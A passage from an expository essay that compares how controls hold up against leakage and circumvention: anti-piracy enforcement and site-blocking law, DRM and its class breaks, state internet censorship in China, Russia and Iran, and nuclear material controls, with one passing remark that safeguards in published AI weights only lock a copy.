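Sweden and France tried to discourage users instead. Sweden's IPRED law of 2009 made it easier for copyright owners to take file-sharers to court. France's HADOPI law created a "three strikes" system, in which people were warned before they faced a penalty. According to Danaher and colleagues' review, Swedish music sales rose by 36% for six months and then returned to normal as enforcement weakened, while French digital music sales rose by about 25%. Aguiar and colleagues cite the same two studies but put both increases at about 25% and say that both faded after six months.

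A credible threat of punishment discourages people from using any pirate site, including those that replace removed ones. But the effect lasts only as long as people expect to be punished, and suing large numbers of customers is expensive and unpopular. Results were worse for films than for music. A study of warning systems in six countries found no increase in box-office revenue.

### Paid streaming as a rival explanation

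Piracy can also decline because the legal product gets better. In the Netherlands, the piracy rate for music fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while the rate for video rose from 11% to 18%. Enforcement can't easily explain why the two moved in opposite directions in the same country. The Dutch researchers, whose survey Aguiar and colleagues cite, attributed the difference to how consumers judged the price and availability of legal music and video. Other research found that Spotify reduced music piracy, and that when material disappeared from Apple's iTunes store, piracy of that material rose.

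German viewers had less reason to switch to legal services when kino.to closed. The site had linked to about 20,000 films. More than three years later, iTunes offered 11,600 in Germany and Netflix about 1,000. A larger legal catalogue may not be enough to reduce piracy. Aguiar and colleagues cite research suggesting that legal services would also have to offer films much earlier and more cheaply.

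Enforcement and legal supply probably reinforce each other. A block makes piracy less convenient, but it can turn pirates into paying customers only if there is a convenient legal alternative. The British blocks of 2013 and 2014 may have worked partly because people could switch to Netflix.

Neither has come close to ending piracy. Madigan (2026), in *America Is the Last Holdout on Site Blocking*, cites an estimate of 17.3 billion visits from the United States to piracy sites in 2024, about 50 per resident. Madigan, who works for the Copyright Alliance, an industry group, blames the lack of an American site-blocking law. One year's total can't establish the cause, but it does show that a great deal of piracy persists in a country with many paid streaming services.

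### Internet providers and site-blocking law

Because pirate sites are easy to replace and often operate abroad, copyright owners have turned to intermediaries, the firms between a supplier and its users. Internet providers are attractive targets because most customers can't replace their provider as easily as a pirate site. Cox Communications, an American provider, received notice of more than 160,000 cases of alleged infringement linked to its customers' connections. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but music companies sued it for continuing to serve known infringers. A jury awarded them $1 billion, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

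On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged its customers to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. Knowing about the infringement and failing to disconnect the customers is not enough. Services like Grokster can still be liable, and so can websites that host pirated material if they profit directly from it. But the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said in *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that internet providers "are no longer an efficient choke point".

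The decision gave copyright owners another reason to ask Congress for a site-blocking law. Madigan counts nearly 60 countries that already block pirate sites. Enforcement in these countries can become careless when blocked sources are replaced quickly. A football match is worth pirating for only about two hours, so a court order that takes a week comes too late. Italy's Piracy Shield system therefore requires providers to block a reported network address within 30 minutes, without a judge's approval.

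Thousands of unrelated websites can share one network address. Butler (2026), in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, reports that in February 2024 Italy's Piracy Shield blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, and cut off more than 40,000 websites. That October it blocked part of Google Drive, cutting Italians off from their files for hours. In Spain, researchers found that blocking fewer than 20 addresses during an hour of football made more than 500,000 legitimate domains unreachable. Butler leads a coalition that opposes site blocking. Madigan dismisses such errors as isolated incidents, but the Spanish figure suggests a more basic problem with blocking shared addresses. Blocking a site by its domain name, as Britain did, is more precise, but the operator can evade it by registering another name.

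Two American bills from September 2026 are meant to address replacement sites while keeping judges involved. Under both, a federal court would first declare a foreign site dedicated to piracy, and could then order intermediaries to block it. Van der Sar explains in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* that orders under the DEFEND IP Act would last a year, and that copyright owners could ask the court to add new addresses whenever the site moved. They could also get an order before a live event began. The bill covers large internet providers and large DNS resolvers, which translate website names into network addresses, but exempts companies that provide only VPNs.

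Representative Darrell Issa's rival to the DEFEND IP Act covers VPN companies with more than 100,000 American users, as Van der Sar reports in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*. It would pay wrongly blocked sites up to $250,000, while the DEFEND IP Act offers them no compensation. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* that Issa's bill would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January. Issa and Senator Thom Tillis, who led the DEFEND IP Act in the Senate, are leaving Congress, so other members would have to reintroduce the bills.

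## Digital rights management: one break serves every copy

Blocking orders and lawsuits deal with copies already in circulation. Media companies have also tried to stop people from making copies, by selling films, songs and games in locked form. Engineers call this digital rights management, or DRM. A typical system encrypts the work and attaches a licence, which the player is supposed to enforce. The licence might allow the work to play on only three of the customer's devices.

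Ordinary encryption keeps outsiders out, but DRM has to restrict the paying customer. A customer who buys a film has to be able to watch it, so the seller must hand over the encrypted film, the key and a player that uses the key to decrypt it. The seller can hide the key inside the player and make the player hard to take apart, but the customer has everything at home and can work on it for months unobserved.

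Very few customers have the skill or patience to do this, but one is enough if the method also works on everyone else's copy. A break that works on every copy or device using the same protection is called a class break. In a DRM system, it may open millions of films. The discoverer can then turn the method into a program that others can run without any skill.

### DVDs, Blu-ray and the law

Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. All DVD players relied on the same system, so the studios could not replace it without making new films unplayable on the players people already owned.

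Distributing DeCSS was already illegal in the United States. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works or to supply tools for breaking them. It can apply even if nobody makes an illegal copy. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses, but those exemptions cover only bypassing a lock, not distributing tools.

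The studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech, as the judges in Bernstein's encryption case had held, but it upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it because the law targeted what the code does, not what it expresses. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. The studios won against one American publisher, but DeCSS still spread on websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, as Biddle, England and colleagues noted in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* in 2002.

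The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a system called AACS, whose designers expected keys to leak and made them replaceable. In February 2007 someone posted a key that worked on all the discs released so far. The body that licensed AACS demanded that websites remove it. When the link-sharing site Digg complied, its users flooded the site with posts containing the key, and Digg stopped removing them the same day. The licensing body then changed the key for new discs, but hackers had the replacement at about the time those discs went on sale. Changing the key also didn't protect the discs already released, which could still be decrypted with the old one.

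### The darknet argument

Biddle and three fellow engineers at Microsoft, which was itself developing DRM, thought that no lock could keep popular works out of circulation. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to disks passed among friends.

The engineers first assume that some users of any widely distributed work will get it in a form they can copy. Among thousands or millions of customers, a few will be experts who can defeat the lock, and even a perfect lock is useless if someone obtains the work before the publisher applies it. The engineers also assume that people will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link those people. It follows that one unlocked copy will reach nearly everyone who wants it, and that a stronger lock can only delay that first copy.

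The assumption about fast connections was doubtful for films in 2002, when Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined or price-conscious people would download a film instead of renting it for a few dollars. Faster internet access has since removed that obstacle. The British blocking orders weaken the assumption about people's willingness to copy, because some people started paying once pirated films became harder to find. Biddle and colleagues recognised that the effectiveness of DRM depends heavily on how copies are distributed. Even sophisticated DRM would be pointless if everyone could get a leaked copy instantly, but weak DRM would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because a break in one group would not help the others.

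The premise that some copy will leak is the best supported of the three, but it applies only to works with many holders. Biddle and colleagues explicitly exclude military and industrial secrets for this reason.

### How the number of holders matters

If each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 3% with 3 holders and 63% with 100. For the group of 100 to be as safe as the group of 3, each holder would have to cut its own risk to about 0.03%. For a film with a million buyers, the chance is 63% even if each buyer has only a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it. Risk also builds up over time, so the 3 holders have about a 26% chance of at least one leak within ten years.

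In practice, holders' risks of leaking a file are seldom independent. If 100 companies protect it with the same software, one flaw can expose all of them. In the extreme case where they all leak together or not at all, a 1% risk at each company means a 1% risk overall, compared with 63% if the risks were independent. But a flaw that exposes 100 companies is worth far more effort to find, and that extra effort raises the 1%.

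An average can also understate the risk. If 99 holders never leak and one certainly will, the average risk is 1%, but a leak is certain. Thieves can look for the weakest holder, so adding one careless holder may raise the risk more than adding ten careful ones.

The security of each DRM device depends heavily on the others because so many share keys. Biddle and colleagues considered proposals to make every player detect hidden marks in copyrighted works and refuse to play unauthorised copies. Most of these schemes needed the same secret key in every detector, so anyone who extracted it from one detector could have defeated all the others. They expected such hardware to become ineffective within days, though consumers would want to keep it for years. One remedy is to share each key among fewer customers. Cable companies could do this more cheaply than satellite broadcasters, which might send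 the same signal to millions of homes.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

DRM that will eventually be broken can still be worth paying for if most revenue comes early. Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells software that publishers build into PC games to prevent tampering with the games' DRM. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated the software's value in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, the study covered 86 games on the online store Steam between 2014 and 2022.

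Pirates cracked some of these games within days and left others intact for months. TechSpot reports that Volckmann found that popularity, price and genre did not predict which games would be cracked quickly. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing as random and compare games cracked early with those still protected. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and a crack after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. On average, Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue.

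Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player counts, so the percentages are approximate. They also don't subtract what publishers pay for Denuvo. Still, the pattern is consistent with several large publishers removing Denuvo some months after launch. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that there is little justification for using it longer than three months. Denuvo repeatedly failed to prevent piracy permanently, but it often lasted long enough to protect early sales, which is what publishers were paying for.

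That became much harder in late 2025. Until then, crackers had removed Denuvo from one game at a time, which takes skilled work. Then two groups released a bypass that left Denuvo in the game but answered its checks. The same approach worked on many games, which made it close to a class break. Tom's Hardware reported in *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* that pirates announced in spring 2026 that they had broken every single-player game with Denuvo. They could now play new games on the day of release.

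If Volckmann's estimates still apply, a break on the first day costs a publisher about a fifth of its revenue. The actual loss may be smaller, because the bypass is more trouble to use than a normal crack. Users have to switch off some of Windows' security features and give software written by pirates deep access to their computers. Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they can't show how many players this has put off.

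In September 2026 Denuvo also sued "voices38", an anonymous cracker who had been removing its software from games completely. The suit covered 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in them, but Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the DMCA lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue. Denuvo first had to identify voices38. Discord had no identifying details left, Reddit refused to hand anything over, and Valve, which runs Steam, produced records for seven accounts with different billing names and links to several countries. In November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days. By then voices38 had released more cracks, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*.

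The lawsuit may have frightened off DenuvOwO, one of the groups behind the bypass. The group announced that it was stopping after Denuvo asked the court for help in identifying voices38, as Sobiraj reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. Its departure may slow the release of new bypasses, but it does not disable the ones players have already downloaded.

### When the lock costs sales

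DRM can also reduce sales by making a product worse for paying customers. Buyers could play a locked song only on approved devices, whereas a pirated copy worked anywhere. Biddle and colleagues predicted that sellers would probably earn more without DRM, because they were competing with pirates on convenience and price.

Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, tested this with albums from the four major record labels. The labels dropped DRM from their catalogues at different times, so Zhang could compare albums that had lost it with albums that still had it. Removing DRM raised digital music sales by 10%. Albums with lower sales gained 30%, while the best-selling albums gained nothing. One plausible reason is that people who could share songs freely introduced their friends to lesser-known artists, whereas most listeners already knew the hits.

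Zhang and Volckmann studied products sold under different conditions, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about whether DRM pays. The songs in Zhang's study were also sold on unprotected CDs, which anyone could copy to a computer, so locking the downloads kept little from pirates while inconveniencing every buyer. The new games with Denuvo in Volckmann's study had no unprotected edition. DRM is more likely to pay when it covers every source of the product and when the product earns most of its money before the DRM is broken.

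### Locking a copy and withholding it

Some games have resisted piracy better because the customer never receives the whole product. In an online multiplayer game, the company's server may run the match, store players' records and connect players to one another. A pirate who copies everything on a player's computer would still lack the server software needed to play against other people.

Contact with a server does not by itself give a game this advantage. After the Denuvo bypass spread, the publisher 2K reportedly began requiring several games, including *NBA 2K26*, to contact Denuvo's servers every 14 days, according to VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*. The bypass can't imitate the server's reply, but as Tom's Hardware points out, someone who fully cracked the game could remove the code that requests it. The game is still a locked copy, because everything needed to play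 it offline is already on the player's computer.

A useful test is whether the product would still work if someone deleted the instruction to contact the server. If it would, the seller has only locked a copy that the user already has. If the product needs a part that exists only on the server, an attacker must steal that part or build a replacement. The safeguards that developers build into published AI model weights only lock a copy.

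Game consoles are protected both by software checks on the machine and by the maker's control of its online network. In January 2011 the hacker George Hotz published a key that Sony's PlayStation 3 used to recognise approved software. Sony could not simply change the key, because millions of consoles and all existing games depended on it. Sony sued Hotz, partly under section 1201, and settled that April. But it still controlled its online network and threatened to ban modified consoles permanently, so their owners could run unapproved software but risked losing online play.

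Withholding also has limits, because it protects only what stays on the server. A streaming company can keep its catalogue on its servers, but it has to send each film to the viewer's screen. Biddle and colleagues noted that in 2002 a television subscriber could record and share programmes with a video-capture card that cost about $100.

Outsiders can also build a substitute for the server. Volunteers did this for Battle.net, the game company Blizzard's online service, with a program called bnetd that did not check whether players had paid for their games. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that they had violated section 1201. Their task was much easier because most of the game was already on players' own machines, so they only had to reproduce the service that connected players.

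Server checks can lock paying customers out of a single-player game when they travel or when the server fails. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) objects that 2K added its check in an update, after people had bought the games, and predicts that the hackers who beat Denuvo will beat the check too.

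## Internet censorship: inconvenience as a barrier

A government that wants to keep people away from a foreign news site doesn't control the site or the reader's computer, but it can control the networks between them. China does this with the Great Firewall, which its Ministry of Public Security has operated since 2003. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that, during the study, the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and nine of the top 20 news sites.

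Getting past the censorship was not hard. A VPN cost between nothing and $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPNs when Chen and Yang began their research. The government could have disrupted most VPNs but usually didn't, presumably because companies needed them for international business. Even so, Chen and Yang estimated that about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

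### Fear, friction and flooding

*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means threatening to punish people for spreading or reading something. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. Flooding means publishing other material to distract or confuse people. Roberts explained to Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that a threat works only if people know about it, while friction and flooding can steer them elsewhere without their noticing. When a page won't load, for example, a reader may blame the connection and click on something else.

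A state that controls the national networks can order internet providers to filter out particular sites, or to slow a service until people give up on it. It can also make app stores remove apps, and make domestic platforms delete posts and hide search results. At the extreme, it can switch off mobile data in a region or cut the whole country off from the global internet. People willing to look for a way around filtering and slowing can find one. A complete shutdown is much harder to get around, but it also stops traffic the government wants to keep.

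People bypass a block only if they want the blocked content enough to take the trouble. Chen and Yang tested how many people want it enough by removing almost all of that trouble.

### Free access in Beijing

In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of China's best universities. They set aside 331 students who already used tools to bypass the firewall and divided the other 1,476 at random. Of these, 963 received a free 18-month subscription to a premium tool that took less than a minute to set up. For the first four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged 650 of the 963 to read foreign news. They gave the same encouragement to 328 students without the free subscription, in case encouragement alone changed people's answers. The remaining 185 students received neither.

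The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, which the firewall blocked.

Only 55% of the students who got access without encouragement activated the tool. The rest weren't simply ignoring messages from the researchers, because 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Of the students who activated the tool, 27% hardly used it afterward. The others spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of these active users regularly read foreign news.

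The newsletters had no visible effect on what students read, but the quizzes did. While the quizzes ran, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Across everyone who received both access and encouragement, including those who never activated the tool, the lasting increase averaged 3.4 minutes a week, about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent on its site. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

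The students had apparently underestimated how useful foreign news would be to them, because they had never read it. If so, censorship helped to make them indifferent, and their indifference made censorship easy to maintain. Chen and Yang infer that a fixed lack of interest had not kept the students away, and neither had fear, since a reward of $2.50 is unlikely to persuade someone who is afraid of the police.

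The news did not spread far among students either. When a student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In the researchers' simulation, giving free access to many more students would not have informed the rest, but giving all of them both access and encouragement would have informed the entire student population. The simulation extrapolates from students in one city, about a quarter of whom dropped out of the study before the final survey. But it suggests why the Great Firewall can leak a lot and still work: most people who get past it aren't looking for political news, and those who find some don't pass much of it on.

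### A habit interrupted

Unlike the students in Beijing, the people studied in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) lost a service they already used. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which had no close Chinese equivalent.

Hobbs and Roberts counted people whose Instagram posts carried a location tag in mainland China. The daily average in their sample fell from 6,368 before China blocked Instagram to 3,376 after, so 53% kept posting, which was only possible by evading the firewall. Some already had a VPN, but many evidently got one that day. The app VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the 6th overnight. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, but the estimate relies on several guesses about how many users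 post and tag their location.

The block roughly halved Instagram's active users in China, but people who had installed a VPN to see Instagram could now see everything else the firewall blocked, which Hobbs and Roberts call a "gateway effect". New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose by about 160,000.

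Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect when a block is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. They contrast Instagram with Google, which China slowed for years after a dispute in 2010 and blocked outright only in 2014, perhaps to wean people off it. This suggests the hypothesis that a gradual block people hardly notice will hold better than a sudden one. Consistent with this, students in Beijing who noticed when China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 spent more time reading it.

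The comparison with Google is suggestive at best, because Hobbs and Roberts did not measure how many of Google's users turned to VPNs. China also made VPNs harder to use from November 2014, so the Instagram block may have held better later than in its first month. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that a health crisis also led people to get around the firewall, at a time when they had an urgent reason to follow the news. Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel of friction" in Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

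### Russia's two attempts to block Telegram

Russia first tried to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, after the company refused to give the security services its encryption keys. Telegram moved its traffic to cloud services run by Amazon and Google. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, responded by blocking millions of their network addresses, which disrupted unrelated businesses while Telegram kept working for most people. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

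The second attempt hurt Telegram much more. Roskomnadzor began restricting WhatsApp in stages in late 2025 and slowing Telegram in February 2026. By June neither worked in Russia without a VPN, according to *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026). It reports measurements by the advertising group Rodnaya Rech showing that between January and May, Telegram's daily audience fell 49% to 40.2 million and WhatsApp's fell 43% to 25.6 million. The daily audience of Max, a state-backed messenger, grew 37% to 68.6 million.

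Russia had several advantages in 2026 that it lacked in 2018. A 2019 law required internet providers to install state-supplied equipment that can recognise a particular service's traffic and slow or block it, so Roskomnadzor no longer had to block IP addresses that the service might share with others. People also had a domestic substitute, Max, which sellers had to install on new phones from September 2025. In July 2026 mobile carriers stopped charging for the data Max used, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) reports. Paid streaming may have helped the British piracy blocks in a similar way, but in Russia the government itself was promoting the alternative.

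The government had also become far more willing to disrupt everyone else. Since 2025 the security service, the FSB, has ordered carriers to shut down mobile internet in various regions for days at a time, saying that Ukrainian drones can use it to navigate. *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an outage of nearly three weeks in Moscow in March 2026. The outages probably reduced the use of messaging apps too, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the blocks.

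Russians looked for ways around blocks even when the restrictions came gradually. They downloaded the five most popular VPNs 9.2 million times from Google's app store in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of new users, since Roskomnadzor keeps blocking VPNs and people have to replace them, but people plainly noticed the staged restrictions. Audience losses were also similar in China and Russia. About 47% of active users left Instagram after China blocked it suddenly, while 43% and 49% left WhatsApp and Telegram after Russia blocked them gradually. The studies measured different things over different periods, so they don't rule out an effect of timing, but they suggest that how much people depend on a service matters at least as much as how gradually they lose it.

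Russia also shows signs of a gateway effect. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reported that Instagram and Discord, which Russia had already blocked, gained users while Telegram was losing half its daily audience. Someone who gets a VPN for WhatsApp can also use it for Instagram and Discord. Inconvenience may also deter people less as they get used to it. Sostav's *WhatsApp впервые за год нарастил аудиторию в России* (2026) reported in October that WhatsApp's monthly audience on Android phones had grown for the first time in a year, though it was still 30% smaller than twelve months before.

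The Russian authorities have tried to make VPNs inconvenient to use. In April 2026, government offices, banks and large online shops began blocking users with active VPNs on Roskomnadzor's instructions. An interior designer in Moscow told Reuters that she turned her VPN on to message friends abroad, turned it off to buy a train ticket, and kept the messaging app Max on a second phone. She could still reach everything she wanted, but someone with less reason to talk to people abroad might not bother with a VPN.

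### Iran's shutdowns

Iran has gone further than Russia by repeatedly switching off most of the network. It cut off nearly the whole country for several days in June 2025, during a war with Israel, and again during mass protests in January 2026. Another shutdown began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). Internet traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level until late May and had recovered to 40% of its 2026 peak by 26 May, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026).

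These blocks in Iran were sudden and conspicuous, yet they held far better than China's block of Instagram, because a VPN needs a working connection to a server abroad and most Iranians no longer had one. Blocking gradually therefore matters mainly when a government leaves the network running. A government willing to turn the network off can stop almost everyone at once, whether they notice or not.

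Even then, a few connections probably survived. Bitcoin activity in Iran fell to roughly 20% of its usual level when the shutdown began but climbed above 75% before it ended. As EconoTimes cautions, these figures can't show whether ordinary households could reach their money. Businesses or officials with special access could account for much of the activity.

After restoring the network, Iran went back to making access inconvenient instead of cutting it off, but the inconvenience was greater than before the shutdown. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in June 2026 users said connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN.

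### Who gets through and who pays

Inconvenience is least effective against the people a government may worry about most. At the elite university in Beijing, 22% of the students in Chen and Yang's study were already bypassing the firewall before the study began, compared with about 3% of internet users nationally. These students came from richer and better-connected families than the other students. Russian officials also use VPNs, and President Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev posts regularly on X, which Russians can't reach without one. Dissidents, journalists and foreign agents have even stronger reasons to learn how to get around censorship. A government can accept that some people will do so if it mainly wants to shape what most people read.

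Internet restrictions mostly inconvenience people who weren't trying to reach anything forbidden. Russians went back to cash and paper maps during the mobile shutdowns, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026). Traffic to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, fell by 10% when shops began turning away VPN users. The restrictions also annoyed groups that rarely criticise the government, including pro-war bloggers and regional governors. Putin's approval rating in a state poll fell from 75.1% in February 2026 to 65.6% in April. Rising prices and war weariness probably also contributed, but that month Putin told lawmakers that relying only on bans was "counterproductive".

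The damage to rights is harder to measure. When friction works, it deprives people of information and they don't know what they have missed. The Beijing students who began reading foreign news became more sceptical of their government and more pessimistic about the economy, so censorship had been shaping their opinions as well as what they read. Pushing people towards a domestic app can also expose their private messages. Critics warn that the Russian state could use Max to track users, though VK, which owns the app, denies this. One of Reuters' sources said some officials remove the microphone and camera from phones that have Max installed.

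A government can limit the harm censorship does to it by exempting the people it needs. Iran sells unrestricted access, known as "Internet Pro", to selected groups. In August 2026, users quoted in Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) complained that their VPNs would no longer connect, and one wrote that only Internet Pro customers could get through, at ten times the normal price. If officials and favoured businesses stay online, the government has less reason to end the restrictions on everyone else.

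## Nuclear weapons controls: scarce materials and visible plants

Unlike internet censorship, nuclear weapons controls can tolerate hardly any leakage, because one more arsenal could kill millions. They have still worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Vermeer counts ten that have ever built them, including South Africa, which made a few and then dismantled them.

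Nuclear weapons controls target the material inside the bomb more than the bomb itself. They have made that material hard to get, but it is less clear whether its scarcity explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons.

### Making the material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The fissile materials used in today's weapons are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Getting one of them is the most important and most difficult step in making a weapon, according to a 2019 text by Rosenthal and Stern excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The United States spent more than four-fifths of its wartime bomb budget on the plants that produced these materials, and about 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. The designers were so sure the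 uranium bomb would work that they didn't test it before the attack on Hiroshima.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. Reactor fuel is typically about 4% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%.

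Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages suggest, because most of the enrichment work comes early, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 4% has had about 60% of the work needed to reach 90%, and uranium at 60% has had about 97%. These figures assume that the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore also make material for bombs.

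The first large enrichment plants pumped uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Gas centrifuges, which engineers made practical around 1960, need far less electricity. Each centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the lighter gas passes to the next machine.

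Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and workers behind heavy shielding then have to dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel to extract the plutonium. Heat from the reactor and gases from the extraction can reveal that plutonium is being produced.

### Inspections and supplier rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the main legal barrier. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes it as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

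Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that none has gone missing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares the core of the system to accounting. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They also take dust samples, which can contain traces of undeclared enrichment. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to discover a loss of that size before anyone could use the material.

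This works best at plants the agency knows about. For undeclared plants, the treaty relies partly on suppliers. They may sell specialised nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material the equipment handles. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries, lists the items that need such inspections. The committee acknowledges that its understandings "have no status in international law" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

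India exposed a weakness in these rules in 1974 by testing a bomb that used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed stricter conditions but did not at first cover dual-use equipment, such as machine tools that can make both car parts and centrifuge parts. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, Iraq and Pakistan used that gap to buy important items from European and other industrial countries. The group closed it only in 1992, after inspectors found how much Iraq had bought from Western companies. It also began requiring a buyer to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, rather than just the items it was importing. (A separate agreement from 1987 covers missiles.)

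### Secret designs and scarce material

The United States first tried to control nuclear weapons by keeping the knowledge secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted almost all information about designing the weapons and producing the material for them. Under the doctrine later called "born secret," such information is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

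Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. Rosenthal and Stern argue that the greatest secret was that a bomb could work at all, which everyone learned when the United States bombed Hiroshima. They think secrecy loses value as countries industrialise and information spreads.

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland tested the doctrine by working out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb, mostly from public sources. The Energy Department sued *The Progressive*, which planned to publish his article, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. While the magazine appealed, a newspaper printed a letter from someone else that described much the same idea. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. As in Bernstein's encryption case twenty years later, the government gave up before a higher court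 could settle whether its rules were constitutional.

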